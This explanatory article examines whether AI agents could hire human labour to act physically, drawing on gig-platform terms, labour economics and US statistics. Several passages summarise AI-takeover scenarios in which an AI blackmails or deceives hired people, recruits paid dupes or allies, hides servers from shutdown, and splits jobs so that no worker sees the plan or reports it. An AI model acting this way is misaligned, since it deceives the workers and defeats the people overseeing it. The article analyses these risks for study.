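# Human labour markets as a route from money to physical action

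## What it means to turn money into physical work

In human labour markets, people sell their working time, or the results of their work, to whoever will pay. Buyers can use these markets to get physical work done in places they never visit. A company with no trucks can have goods moved, for example, and an investor abroad can have a house built. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts. It has no body, but if it has money, it can also hire people to do physical work. A long-running argument about the risks of advanced AI depends partly on how much an agent could do this way, and on whether money buys labour more easily than new computer chips or electric power.

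### One job, from payment to result

Suppose a buyer has bought a second-hand laser cutter and a flat-packed steel workbench from a seller in a distant city. The buyer wants both in a rented workshop across the city, with the bench assembled, by the end of the week. The buyer has a payment card but no staff in the city.

Taskrabbit, an online marketplace for short jobs, is one way to book the move. Under its delivery terms (Taskrabbit, 2026), "Helpers" bring a vehicle and "Hands" bring only their labour. When they accept the job, they enter a contract with the customer. Taskrabbit is not a party to it, does not supervise the work and supplies no tools. The terms also bar vehicles rated above about 10,000 pounds, so a machine that needs a larger one would have to go by a regulated carrier. If a worker's negligence breaks the cutter, the standard cover is $300 ($1,000 for a whole-apartment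 move), and it does not apply if the buyer failed to have the machine properly packed. Taskrabbit may offer extra cover for sale. Without it, the buyer of a cutter worth several thousand dollars has to recover the rest from the worker or bear the loss.

Assembling the bench is a separate booking on the company's main marketplace. Under Taskrabbit's general terms (2024), the client chooses the worker and must check that the worker holds any licence the task requires, while the worker sets the rate and brings the tools. Under Taskrabbit's *Fees, Payments, and Cancellation Supplemental Terms* (2025), the client owes the worker's fee and any agreed expenses, plus a service charge, a "Trust & Support" fee and tax. Taskrabbit charges the client's card after receiving notice that the task is complete. The payment goes through an outside payment company, where the worker must already have opened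 an account and passed a vetting or validation step.

The job needs more than the invoice covers. Somebody has to unlock the seller's garage and later the workshop, and the cutter needs a suitable electrical supply there. Labour needs tools, materials, sites, permits and power before it can produce anything, and economists call these complementary inputs. The workers bring some of them, and the buyer has to arrange the others, often by hiring again. Taskrabbit's terms let a customer appoint someone to be present and give instructions, and make the customer responsible for what that person does. The delivery terms also require users to be adults who can enter binding contracts, and forbid using AI to create an account. An AI agent that followed those terms would need a person or a company to hold the account for it.

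### Why the question arises in arguments about AI risk

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He thought some of a very capable AI system's behavior would be predictable whatever its final goal, because certain intermediate goals help with almost any final one. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Acquiring resources is one of these intermediate goals. A system built to calculate digits of pi and a system built to cure a disease would both do better with more computers, energy and materials.

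Bostrom's discussion of resources mostly concerns a superintelligence with mature technology, up to self-reproducing space probes, but one qualification also applies to less advanced agents. If an agent has no easy way to acquire resources, or to convert generic resources into useful infrastructure, gathering more may not be worthwhile. Hired labour could provide a way to make that conversion. An agent with money but no way to spend it on physical work can affect only what happens on computers, whereas one that can pay movers, machinists and builders can also act in the physical world. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that AI safety activists have often warned that a disembodied system could become dangerous by paying people. Such hiring has begun on a small scale. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes an office AI agent that found and paid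 a worker to assemble a gym.

Philosophers dispute how much follows from instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to ask whether an agent with randomly generated goals, with no outcome favoured in advance, would more likely than not choose the option that brings more power. Tarsney's answer is a qualified yes. In many situations, though, the agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing what it wants, so the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

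*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a different objection. Even if money would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue money, let alone by any means. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this.

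Both papers are about what AI agents will want. How far money can get an agent the physical results it wants is a separate, mostly empirical question. The answer is much the same for harmless and dangerous buyers, unless workers refuse the job or the law forbids it. An agent's motives, and so the philosophical dispute, matter more if hired labour is quick and dependable, because slow, expensive and unreliable labour would limit even a power-seeking agent.

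### Fungibility and liquidity

An agent that hires a person gains whatever that person can do, including driving, lifting, entering buildings and looking around a room. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* takes this point from a paper by the legal scholar Joshua Krook. Money is highly fungible, in the sense that it can be exchanged for or used to do many different things. The money spent on moving the laser cutter could instead have paid for a roof repair or a week of night watchmen. A computer chip can run an enormous range of programs, but it cannot do physical work such as carrying a workbench.

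Even when fungibility is high, a buyer may face a long wait or a ruinous price, so liquidity also matters. Liquidity is how quickly, and in what quantity, money can be exchanged for something without pushing up its price. Macrosynergy's *Basics of market liquidity risk* quotes a financial-market definition that starts from the amount one can invest without moving the market, then lists five traits of a liquid market: low transaction costs, fast execution, plenty of standing orders, little price movement when a large order arrives, and new orders that correct imbalances. The list needs some adapting for labour, because afternoons of work aren't interchangeable the way shares in a company are. Four measures capture most of what liquidity means for labour.

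Lead time is the time between committing money and having the worker, machine or power connection ready for use. Hiring two movers in a large city may take hours, while getting a new high-voltage connection can take years.

Price impact is the rise in price that a buyer's own purchases cause. Hiring two movers on a Tuesday has no visible effect on what movers charge, but a buyer who wants five hundred that day has to pay more to draw people away from other work. If a 1 percent rise in pay attracts 2 percent more labour, getting 10 percent more labour requires raising pay by about 5 percent, possibly for everyone already on the job as well.

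The quantity available is the number of suitable workers a buyer can get in a given place by a given date, at a price the buyer will accept. In the short run, offering more money can't raise this number past a certain limit, because only so many people hold the relevant licence or live within reach of the site.

The remaining measure is reliability, the chance that the worker does the job as ordered, which has no close equivalent in finance. A mover may fail to turn up, or may leave the bench half bolted in a room the buyer cannot see. Platforms screen workers but do not vouch for them. Under Taskrabbit's general terms, a label such as "elite" or "background checked" means only that the worker completed a registration step or met certain criteria. Reliability also falls as a job gains steps. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a job with three steps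 (collect, move, assemble) succeeds 86 percent of the time and a job with twenty steps 36 percent. A buyer can improve these odds by paying for inspection or having bad work redone, so poor reliability tends to result in a longer lead time and a higher price.

### Three ways to hire

A buyer without staff can get physical work done through three main channels. A gig platform such as Taskrabbit matches buyers with workers for single tasks or short shifts. A staffing firm employs workers and supplies them to client businesses for a fee. A contractor charges for delivering a result, usually with its own tools and methods. The table shows the typical arrangement in each.

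| | Gig platform | Staffing firm | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the worker | The buyer, from profiles, or the platform's software | The staffing firm | The contractor |
| Who employs the worker | Usually nobody: the terms treat the worker as self-employed | The staffing firm, in some legal systems jointly with the client | The contractor, unless it works alone |
| Who supervises | The worker, following the buyer's instructions | The client business | The contractor |
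| Who supplies tools | The worker | Usually the client business | The contractor |
| Who carries the risk | Buyer and worker, with limited cover from the platform | Firm and client share the duties of an employer; the client bears the cost of poor output | The contractor, up to what the contract promises and the contractor can pay |

Staffing firms are an option for a buyer who wants many workers soon, but the arrangement assumes that the client has someone on site. The World Employment Confederation, the industry's trade body, makes speed a selling point in *Private Employment Services Industry*. The International Labour Organization's *Private Employment Agencies Convention, C181, 1997*, a treaty, defines the client as a "user enterprise" that assigns the workers' tasks and supervises them. American safety law also gives the client duties. In a memorandum to its field staff, the Occupational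 Safety and Health Administration generally treats the staffing firm and the host business as joint employers (OSHA (2014)), and an OSHA bulletin makes the host responsible for required training on the hazards of its own site. Neither business can contract out of these duties. A buyer with no premises or supervisor cannot easily fill the host's role and would have to hire a supervisor first.

A contractor supplies supervision as well as labour. The buyer describes the result, the contractor finds and directs the crew, and the price includes a charge for management and for the risk of things going wrong. For a large job at a distance, hiring a contractor probably leaves the least work for a buyer without a body, though the buyer still needs a clear specification and some way of checking the result.

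Gig platforms vary more than the table suggests. Taskrabbit's *Terms & Conditions for the IKEA Furniture Assembly Category* replace the client's choice of worker with automatic assignment and the worker's own rate with a flat rate for each product. This saves the buyer time but makes the platform more like an employer, and courts and regulators may look past the wording of the contract. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* directs member states to classify platform workers mainly by how they actually work and are paid. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, interprets this to mean that a worker who cannot negotiate the price or build up an independent clientele does not become self-employed just because a contract says so. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the convention binds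 only countries that ratify it. Under its own terms, the convention cannot come into force before June 2027.

U.S. wage law raises a similar question. A rule that the U.S. Department of Labor proposed in February 2026 distinguishes workers who are really in business from those who depend economically on an employer, and gives most weight to control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The final version followed in November and renews this "economic reality" test, according to *DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule* (Golden, 2026). A buyer who dictates every step of the work through a phone may therefore take on an employer's obligations unintentionally.

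### Existing capacity and added capacity

Money buys existing labour, chips and power faster than it creates more of them. Hiring a licensed electrician who has a free week can take one phone call, but training a new one takes years. Renting time on a chip already running in a data centre can take minutes, which is faster than hiring almost anybody, but building a plant to make more chips takes years. Where the grid has electricity to spare, buying it takes an ordinary utility contract, while a new power station has to be built.

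Comparisons of how fast money turns into labour and into computing should separate existing capacity from added capacity. Hiring a trained worker is comparable to renting a running chip, and renting the chip may well be faster and more reliable, since two chips of the same model perform almost identically. Building a chip plant is comparable to training a new cohort of electricians. The fact that a mover can be booked in hours while a chip plant takes years to build therefore doesn't show that money turns into labour faster than into computing.

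The line between the two kinds of capacity is less sharp for labour than for machines. People work overtime, move to other cities and change trades. A delivery driver can learn to assemble workbenches in an afternoon, but a chip plant cannot switch to making transformers. The stock of existing labour therefore depends heavily on the task. It is large for carrying and assembling, and much smaller for high-voltage wiring. The size of the order also matters. A buyer who hires ten electricians takes them from other customers without changing the total number. A buyer who wants ten thousand hires the idle ones, draws others from their current jobs with rising pay, and then has to wait for more people to finish training.

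With orders that large, labour is also no longer an alternative to chips and power. Building chip plants and power lines takes electricians, welders and crane operators, so a shortage of those workers holds up all three. Labour also depends on power, since hiring more electricians does not help a workshop if the local grid cannot supply enough power to run it.

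## Theoretical arguments about what hired labour can achieve

Theory can establish the conditions under which an agent's money produces a physical result, and an upper limit on that result. Finding out how many people will accept an offer at a given wage, or how often strangers do a job badly, requires measurement. Writers on AI risk have argued mostly about the conditions. The upper limits come largely from economics, much of it decades older than the AI debate.

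### Acting through paid people

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined an early scenario that needs very little labour. An AI works out how to make proteins assemble into tiny working machinery and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It then pays, blackmails or fools one person into receiving the vials by courier and mixing them as instructed, which gives the AI machinery of its own.

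Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also has an AI recruiting people while it secretly prepares a takeover. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *Nick Bostrom* (2018), the AI gathers resources by "employing online humans as paid dupes" and by hacking computer systems, including automated laboratories. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence would not make plans with weaknesses that people could detect. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that Bostrom wrongly assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. The objection has some force for hired labour, because workers still have to drive to the site and lift the load even if a cleverer employer can write better instructions and tell better lies.

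Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* considers AI systems that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely can do, without assuming superhuman talent. Their advantage is their number. Karnofsky supposes that training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. The copies could earn money from trading and research, but people could still switch off their servers, so they would need property where nobody could reach them. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to see. The AI systems could also make some deals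 themselves by signing contracts digitally and paying from a bank account or in cryptocurrency.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, treat an AI's dependence on people as temporary. According to The Spectator, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) says a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, a listener points out that Yudkowsky's own doomsday scenario relies on humans to make a virus. Yudkowsky replies that a civilisation of a billion geniuses, thinking 10,000 times faster than people and starting with only an internet connection, would want a physical presence of its own and would not be content to work only through human hands, however many people were willing to help. MIRI's *The Problem* compares human workers to horses, which people stopped using once they had cars. It also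 grants that fast thinking doesn't speed up everything, just as a car that is 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. This limit would apply to an AI that still relied on hired people.

These texts differ in their details, but the argument from paid labour needs five premises:

1. The agent can get money and keep control of it.
2. It can make deals at a distance, either directly or through a person who fronts for it.
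3. Enough people with the right skills will do the work at a price it can pay.
4. The separate pieces of work add up to the intended result, which means that the complementary inputs are there when the workers need them.
5. Nobody who could stop the project learns enough about it in time.

The third and fifth premises are easier or harder to meet depending on what the workers know. Much of the physical work in these scenarios could go to unwitting workers, who do an ordinary job for ordinary pay and never ask what it is for. For example, a DNA laboratory might fill an order, or a builder might put up a warehouse. In Karnofsky's scenario, "unwitting, or allied" people manufacture robots that contain hidden back doors. Deception becomes necessary when a job looks suspicious. If a stranger asks someone to mix unmarked vials at home, that person will want an explanation and would refuse if told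 the truth.

The secure headquarters probably requires willing allies. Whoever holds the title to the land, signs the tax returns and talks to inspectors for several years will see a great deal, and a cover story would have to explain all of it. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems recruit such people with threats and tricks, but also with sincere promises of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. Such allies are much harder to find than movers and can't be hired through gig platforms.

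Yudkowsky's scenario needs one helper, but it also depends on a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made. Karnofsky's depends on no single breakthrough of that kind, but could need a large workforce for years. An AI that can invent less has to hire more people, so the ordinary limits on hiring matter more.

### How much more workers could do under AI direction

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how much AI direction could add to human physical work. It describes industry expanding in three stages: AI systems direct human labourers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and finally very small machines take over production. Directing people comes first because human bodies already exist and only the AI's thinking has to improve. Workers would wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and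 an AI would advise each of them moment by moment. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and adjust the plan for a large project as it tracked everyone's progress.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much output could grow by multiplying three gains. Studies of output within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, so good advice might double what a typical worker gets done. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better planning might triple output. Office workers displaced by AI could move into manual work and double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten. They present the figure as rough and expect the pace of growth to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

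A single buyer could get only part of this gain. An agent that hires 50 people does not benefit from a doubling of the world's manual workforce, except perhaps through lower wages. That leaves a gain of about sixfold for each hour of labour it buys. To get the threefold part of that, the agent must control how the work is organised as well as the individual worker.

The researcher David Manheim objected that the estimate assumes productivity is normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. If a few workers are many times better than the average, bringing everyone up to their level would gain far more than a factor of two. Manheim granted that most productivity studies measure performance in ways that leave little room for extremes. Benjamin Todd, who has written on differences in productivity, replied that the studies usually find normally distributed output even when they use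 objective measures, and that strongly skewed distributions appear clearly only in fairly elite knowledge work. Todd accepted that the true spread could be wider, because the studies don't measure effects such as a worker's influence on a team's morale.

Todd's reply seems right for lifting and carrying, since no mover carries ten times the average load. Manheim's point is stronger for repair work, where one mechanic may find in minutes a fault that another never finds. The difference is knowledge that an AI could pass on through an earpiece.

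Davidson also agreed, in an exchange with a reader, that the gain would take years to arrive and, with technology held fixed, would stop at some point because there are only so many humans to direct. Davidson left open the more speculative possibility that AI systems might eventually discover far better ways to organise companies and raise output more than a hundredfold.

This exchange left some weaknesses in the tenfold figure unresolved. Top firms tend to have better workers and machines as well as better managers, so multiplying the gain from workers by the gain from firms probably counts some of the same advantage twice. The assumed doubling of the manual workforce is also doubtful worldwide, because manual workers already outnumber office workers. The estimate also leaves out equipment. Economists often assume that output rises with labour to the power 0.6 and with equipment to the power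 0.4. On that assumption, twelve times as much effective labour using the same machines would yield 12^0.6, or about 4.4 times the output. If better organisation also tripled what the machines could do, output would rise to about seven times the original level. Either increase would still be enormous, though less than tenfold.

### How long human labour would stay necessary

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any human labour. Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, thinks they will more likely than not be able to within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

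Cotra and Lee are closer on an intermediate stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but doubts that anyone would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't. They differ on how many people it would take. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee first says tens of millions, then declines to settle on a figure but insists that thousands are too few, because people would be needed in so many places. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, somebody has to be there to do what the machines can't, even if robots do 99 percent of the task. The same goes for telephone poles and crawl spaces everywhere.

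Lee also questions whether an AI would know enough to direct hired workers. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the plants might take decades, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of people who run particular machines. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI systems on that knowledge, and that very capable systems could recover it by trial and error. Until AI systems acquire it in one of these ways, an agent that wants chips made has to hire the specialists rather than direct untrained people through earpieces.

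In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects the dependence on human labour to end sooner once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Binder argues that the inability to manufacture workers has always been the one critical constraint on physical production, and that robots would remove it. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks.

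The robots have to be built first, though. In Binder's model of that build-out, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods rise, and more people may work in factories during the boom. Overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions a similar intermediate step in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Hired labour would then be most useful to an AI just when other investors were bidding for the same workers. How far wages would rise depends on how people respond to higher pay, which can't be predicted from theory.

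Binder argues that production can grow substantially even if some tasks resist automation. If one task in twenty still needs a person, the people freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That figure is correct as an upper limit, but in practice the freed workers would need the right skills and would have to live near the work or move to it. Lee's mine in Chile could therefore be short of workers while millions of former office workers looked for jobs elsewhere.

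### When labour has to wait for a machine

Binder uses tables of a kind that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, which record what each industry buys from every other. Calculations with such tables usually treat production as a recipe with fixed proportions. With two ingredients, the recipe is

output = min(L/a, K/b)

where L is the amount of labour available, K is the amount of equipment, a is the labour that one unit of output requires, and b is the equipment it requires. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Whichever input is scarcer sets the output, and any surplus of the other adds nothing.

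Suppose a buyer wants to open a small plant for machine parts, and each production line needs 40 workers and one large transformer. A staffing firm can supply the workers in five days, but the transformer takes two years. On day five the plant has 40 workers and no transformer, so it can run min(40/40, 0/1) = 0 lines. With 400 workers it would still run none, and once the transformer arrived it could run only one. Paying 40 people $1,000 a week to wait for two years would cost about $4.2 million, so a sensible buyer orders the transformer on the first day and hires the workers shortly before it is due. The project takes as long as its slowest input, so hiring faster would not shorten it.

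Real recipes are less rigid. The buyer could rent a building that already has a connection, run diesel generators, or choose machines that need less power. Most of these options use existing capacity, and they get harder to find as the order grows. Over a longer period, extra workers could build extra transformers, if the factories and materials existed. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. A whole economy evidently doesn't change its recipes fast, but a single determined buyer looking for a way around one missing part may adapt faster.

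The formula also shows that hired labour achieves the most when equipment is already in place and idle. Labour is then the scarce input, so a small payment can produce a lot of value. For example, a laser cutter in a distant garage is useless to its new owner until two movers collect it. An AI agent that looks for idle machines, vacant workshops and firms with spare capacity will therefore get far more from its wage bill than one that tries to build an industry from scratch.

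### The cost of dealing with strangers

The wage is only part of what labour costs. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because buying everything piece by piece in the market has costs of its own. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. Employing someone replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. A firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

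Splitting work into gigs multiplies the cost of hiring. If 40 hours of work pays $25 an hour and each hire costs $10 in fees and checks, one person hired for the week costs $1,010. Eighty people hired for half an hour each cost $1,800, plus travel and the time each spends working out what the previous person did.

An AI agent could reduce some of these costs sharply. It can compare a thousand profiles and draft a thousand contracts for little money, and if Karnofsky's numbers are roughly right, it could assign a full-time manager to every worker. Coase expected firms to grow as inventions such as the telephone made it cheaper to organise people at a distance, but he added in a footnote that most inventions also make the market cheaper to use. It is similarly unclear whether AI would favour large workforces under one employer or vast numbers of small contracts. Under either arrangement, a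 worker could still spend half an hour in traffic or a day waiting for someone to bring a key.

A separate difficulty is that effort can be hard to observe. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), used the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight loaded each day doesn't reveal how hard either of them worked, so both have a reason to slack. Their solution is a supervisor who keeps whatever is left after paying the others, and so has a reason to watch them carefully. A contractor working for a fixed price has much the same incentive, which is a strong argument for hiring one when the buyer can't watch the site.

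Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) mathematically models an employer who sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. Tying pay to results gives the worker a reason to try, but it also makes pay depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants extra money for that. Any further information about effort, such as a time-stamped photograph sent to a remote buyer, makes a better contract possible.

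*Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows why sharing the proceeds among a crew gives each worker too little reason to work hard. If ten workers split the value of their output equally, a worker whose extra effort adds $40 receives only $4 of it. An outsider can motivate them better by promising everyone full pay if the team reaches a target and much less if it misses. An AI buyer could be that outsider, but it would save money by declaring that the team had missed the target, so the workers need some reason to trust it, such as a platform that holds the money.

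How often a buyer must inspect work depends on what the worker gains by cutting corners and loses if caught. Suppose a worker assembling a steel bench saves $40 worth of trouble by leaving out the floor anchors, but loses a $120 fee if the buyer finds out. A worker who cares only about money will do the job properly if the chance of being caught is at least one in three, since a third of $120 is $40. The buyer therefore has to catch at least that share of skipped jobs, or raise the fee so that the worker has more to lose. An honest worker needs no inspection, but the buyer can't tell in advance who is honest. An inspector who is also a stranger on an hourly fee can cut corners too.

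The body cameras that Davidson and Hadshar describe would make monitoring workers much cheaper, if workers accepted them, but cameras record only what is in front of them. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding the visible part of a job draws effort away from the rest. A worker whose pay depends on a photograph of the finished bench will make it look good, whether or not the bolts are tight.

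### Long chains of steps

In a job with many steps, a small chance of failure at each step can add up to a large chance that the whole job fails. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product requires several tasks, and a worker of quality q preserves on average a fraction q of the product's value. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' qualities multiplied together, so one worker's very poor performance can ruin everybody else's work. If a failed step makes the whole result worthless, q is the chance that the step succeeds. Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent at every step of a twenty-step job then raises the chance of success from 36 to 82 percent.

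Kremer was mainly interested in how this affects hiring. Raising one worker's reliability from 95 to 99 percent adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of success if the other nineteen are at 99 percent, but only 1.5 points if they are at 95. Reliable workers are therefore worth most to employers who already have reliable workers, and those employers can outbid everyone else for them. If the model is right, a newcomer who hires whoever is available at short notice will tend to get workers those employers did not keep. The newcomer could pay more for better workers, but a single excellent electrician on an otherwise careless crew would not be worth the premium.

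The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that nobody can repair a mistake. If the buyer notices every failure and has the failed step redone once, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the chain of twenty succeeds 95 percent of the time, for about 5 percent more labour plus the cost of checking. If the buyer notices only four failures in five, the chain succeeds 79 percent of the time. For ordinary work, a buyer may therefore gain more from good inspection than from better workers. Redoing a step does not help when the failure has destroyed something irreplaceable, such as the only transformer.

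Keeping a project secret is a chain of this kind, because a report cannot be taken back. Suppose a project depends on nobody reporting it, and each hired person has a 1 percent chance of becoming suspicious enough to do so. The chance of at least one report is 18 percent with 20 people and 63 percent with 100. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since the authorities might ignore a single report, and suspicions may cluster on one odd job rather than arise independently. The mechanism still applies to Bostrom's paid dupes, however well the AI plans, unless it can choose workers and write instructions so carefully that the 1 percent falls close to zero.

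A buyer with something to hide therefore has to choose between splitting the work into small, separate jobs and hiring one contractor to run all of it. Splitting the work keeps each worker from knowing the whole plan, but it requires more contracts and handovers and involves more people who might talk. A single contractor supervises the crew and removes most of the handovers, but has to see the plan. A buyer with nothing to hide can hire the contractor without that risk, so physical work is cheaper and more dependable for honest buyers than for dangerous ones.

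## Labour-market statistics compared with chips and power

Official statistics and company reports help show how many people a buyer could hire and how soon they could start, which theory leaves open. Those for the United States are recent and detailed. These sources describe the whole market, so estimating what one buyer could get from it takes some arithmetic.

### How many people start jobs

Every month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers how many people they hired and how many left. In October 2026 employers hired 5.365 million people, equal to 3.4 percent of total employment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The monthly total doesn't vary much. It was 4.8 million in February, according to the BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and 5.1 million in July. Someone who hired 10,000 people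 in October would have accounted for about 0.2 percent of American hiring that month.

Nearly all of this hiring replaces people who have left. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) puts October's departures at 5.2 million. Payrolls grew by 885,000 over the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026), while employers made roughly 60 million hires, or about 70 for every job added. In November payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), although employers presumably still hired about five million people.

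Many of those people come straight from another job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 3.1 million of July's 5.1 million departures as quits, and people often quit because they have another job lined up. That doesn't matter to a buyer who needs one bench assembled, but a buyer with a very large project may hire electricians away from the factory that was making its transformers.

Some people could start work without leaving other employers short of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 7.0 million Americans were unemployed in August 2026 and another 4.4 million worked part time because they couldn't get full-time hours. A further 5.7 million wanted a job but were not looking for one or could not take one at the time. The total of about 17 million is a generous measure of idle labour because it includes people who live far from the work,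 lack the skills or can't start right away. Employers also compete for these people, and 7.7 million openings were unfilled at the end of October.

### People who already work by the job

The monthly hiring figures cover employees. They leave out most of the people a buyer without staff would turn to first, because a self-employed mover who takes a Saturday job has not been "hired" in the statistical sense. BLS counts these workers in a separate survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) gives these totals for people's main jobs in July 2023:

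- 11.9 million independent contractors, who were 7.4 percent of everyone employed
- 2.8 million on-call workers, who report only when an employer needs them
- 945,000 workers paid by a temporary help agency
- 862,000 workers whom a contract firm supplied to its clients

Together they total about 16.5 million people, and another 1.9 million worked as independent contractors in a second job. The survey also counted 6.9 million people in "contingent" jobs, meaning jobs they did not expect to last. The two counts overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

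Much independent contracting is not physical work. It is most common in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, where 28.1 percent of workers do it, but it also covers 15.1 percent of workers in construction and extraction and 13.2 percent in cleaning and grounds maintenance. Independent contractors are used to working for strangers, so a remote buyer can approach them more easily. Most are also busy, as about 71 percent worked full time. Eighty percent preferred their arrangement to a traditional job.

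Agency workers are fewer, but a buyer can order them in bulk. Estimates of their number vary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Temporary Help Services* (2026) shows 2.526 million jobs in October 2026. The American Staffing Association's *Staffing Employment and Sales Rebound in Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports an average of two million temporary and contract workers a week in late 2025. Both figures are more than twice the 945,000 in the household survey. Part of the gap exists because employers' payrolls count jobs rather than people and include the agencies' own office staff. Some temps probably also name the client when an interviewer asks who employs them.

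For a buyer who needs workers quickly, turnover matters more than the total. *Staffing Firms Employed 1,369,200 Workers in Texas* (American Staffing Association, 2026) gives national figures of 2.2 million temps in an average week, 11.2 million over a year and an average tenure of 10.1 weeks. Dividing the yearly number by 52 gives about 215,000 people starting agency work each week. A buyer who needs a few hundred workers can compete for these people without having to lure anyone out of a permanent job.

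Agency employment also varies with the season, usually peaking in the fourth quarter and dropping in the first. The American Staffing Association's *U.S. Staffing Industry’s Seasonal Declines Narrow in First Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a drop of 154,000 jobs, or 7.5 percent, between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Warehouse crews should therefore be easier to hire in January than in the weeks before Christmas.

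Demand for temps has been recovering after several years of decline. Yosif (2026), in *American Staffing Association chief economist*, wrote in August that the staffing industry had added the second-highest number of jobs that year among more than 300 industries, with demand rising in construction and transportation, among other fields. Yosif, who works for the staffing firms' trade body, also wrote that the industry had grown every month in 2026, but the later BLS series shows a fall of 10,000 jobs in July. The series still supports the general upward trend, since October's figure was 18,500 above June's.

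### Counting platform workers

Estimates of platform work are much less certain. People Matters, a business publication, reports that the ILO cites a range of 150 million to 400 million platform workers worldwide, including about 85 million in China and 40 million in Europe. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) gives a World Bank range of 154 million to 435 million for 2023. In both ranges the upper figure is nearly three times the lower one, so the estimates are not much help in planning a project.

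The World Bank range comes from a 2023 report, *Working Without Borders*, about people who do tasks over the internet, such as translating, programming and labelling images. Dragstra presents it as a count of platform workers in general, but a buyer can't hire most of these people for physical work such as carrying boxes, because they may live on another continent. The ILO range is so similar that it may come from the same research.

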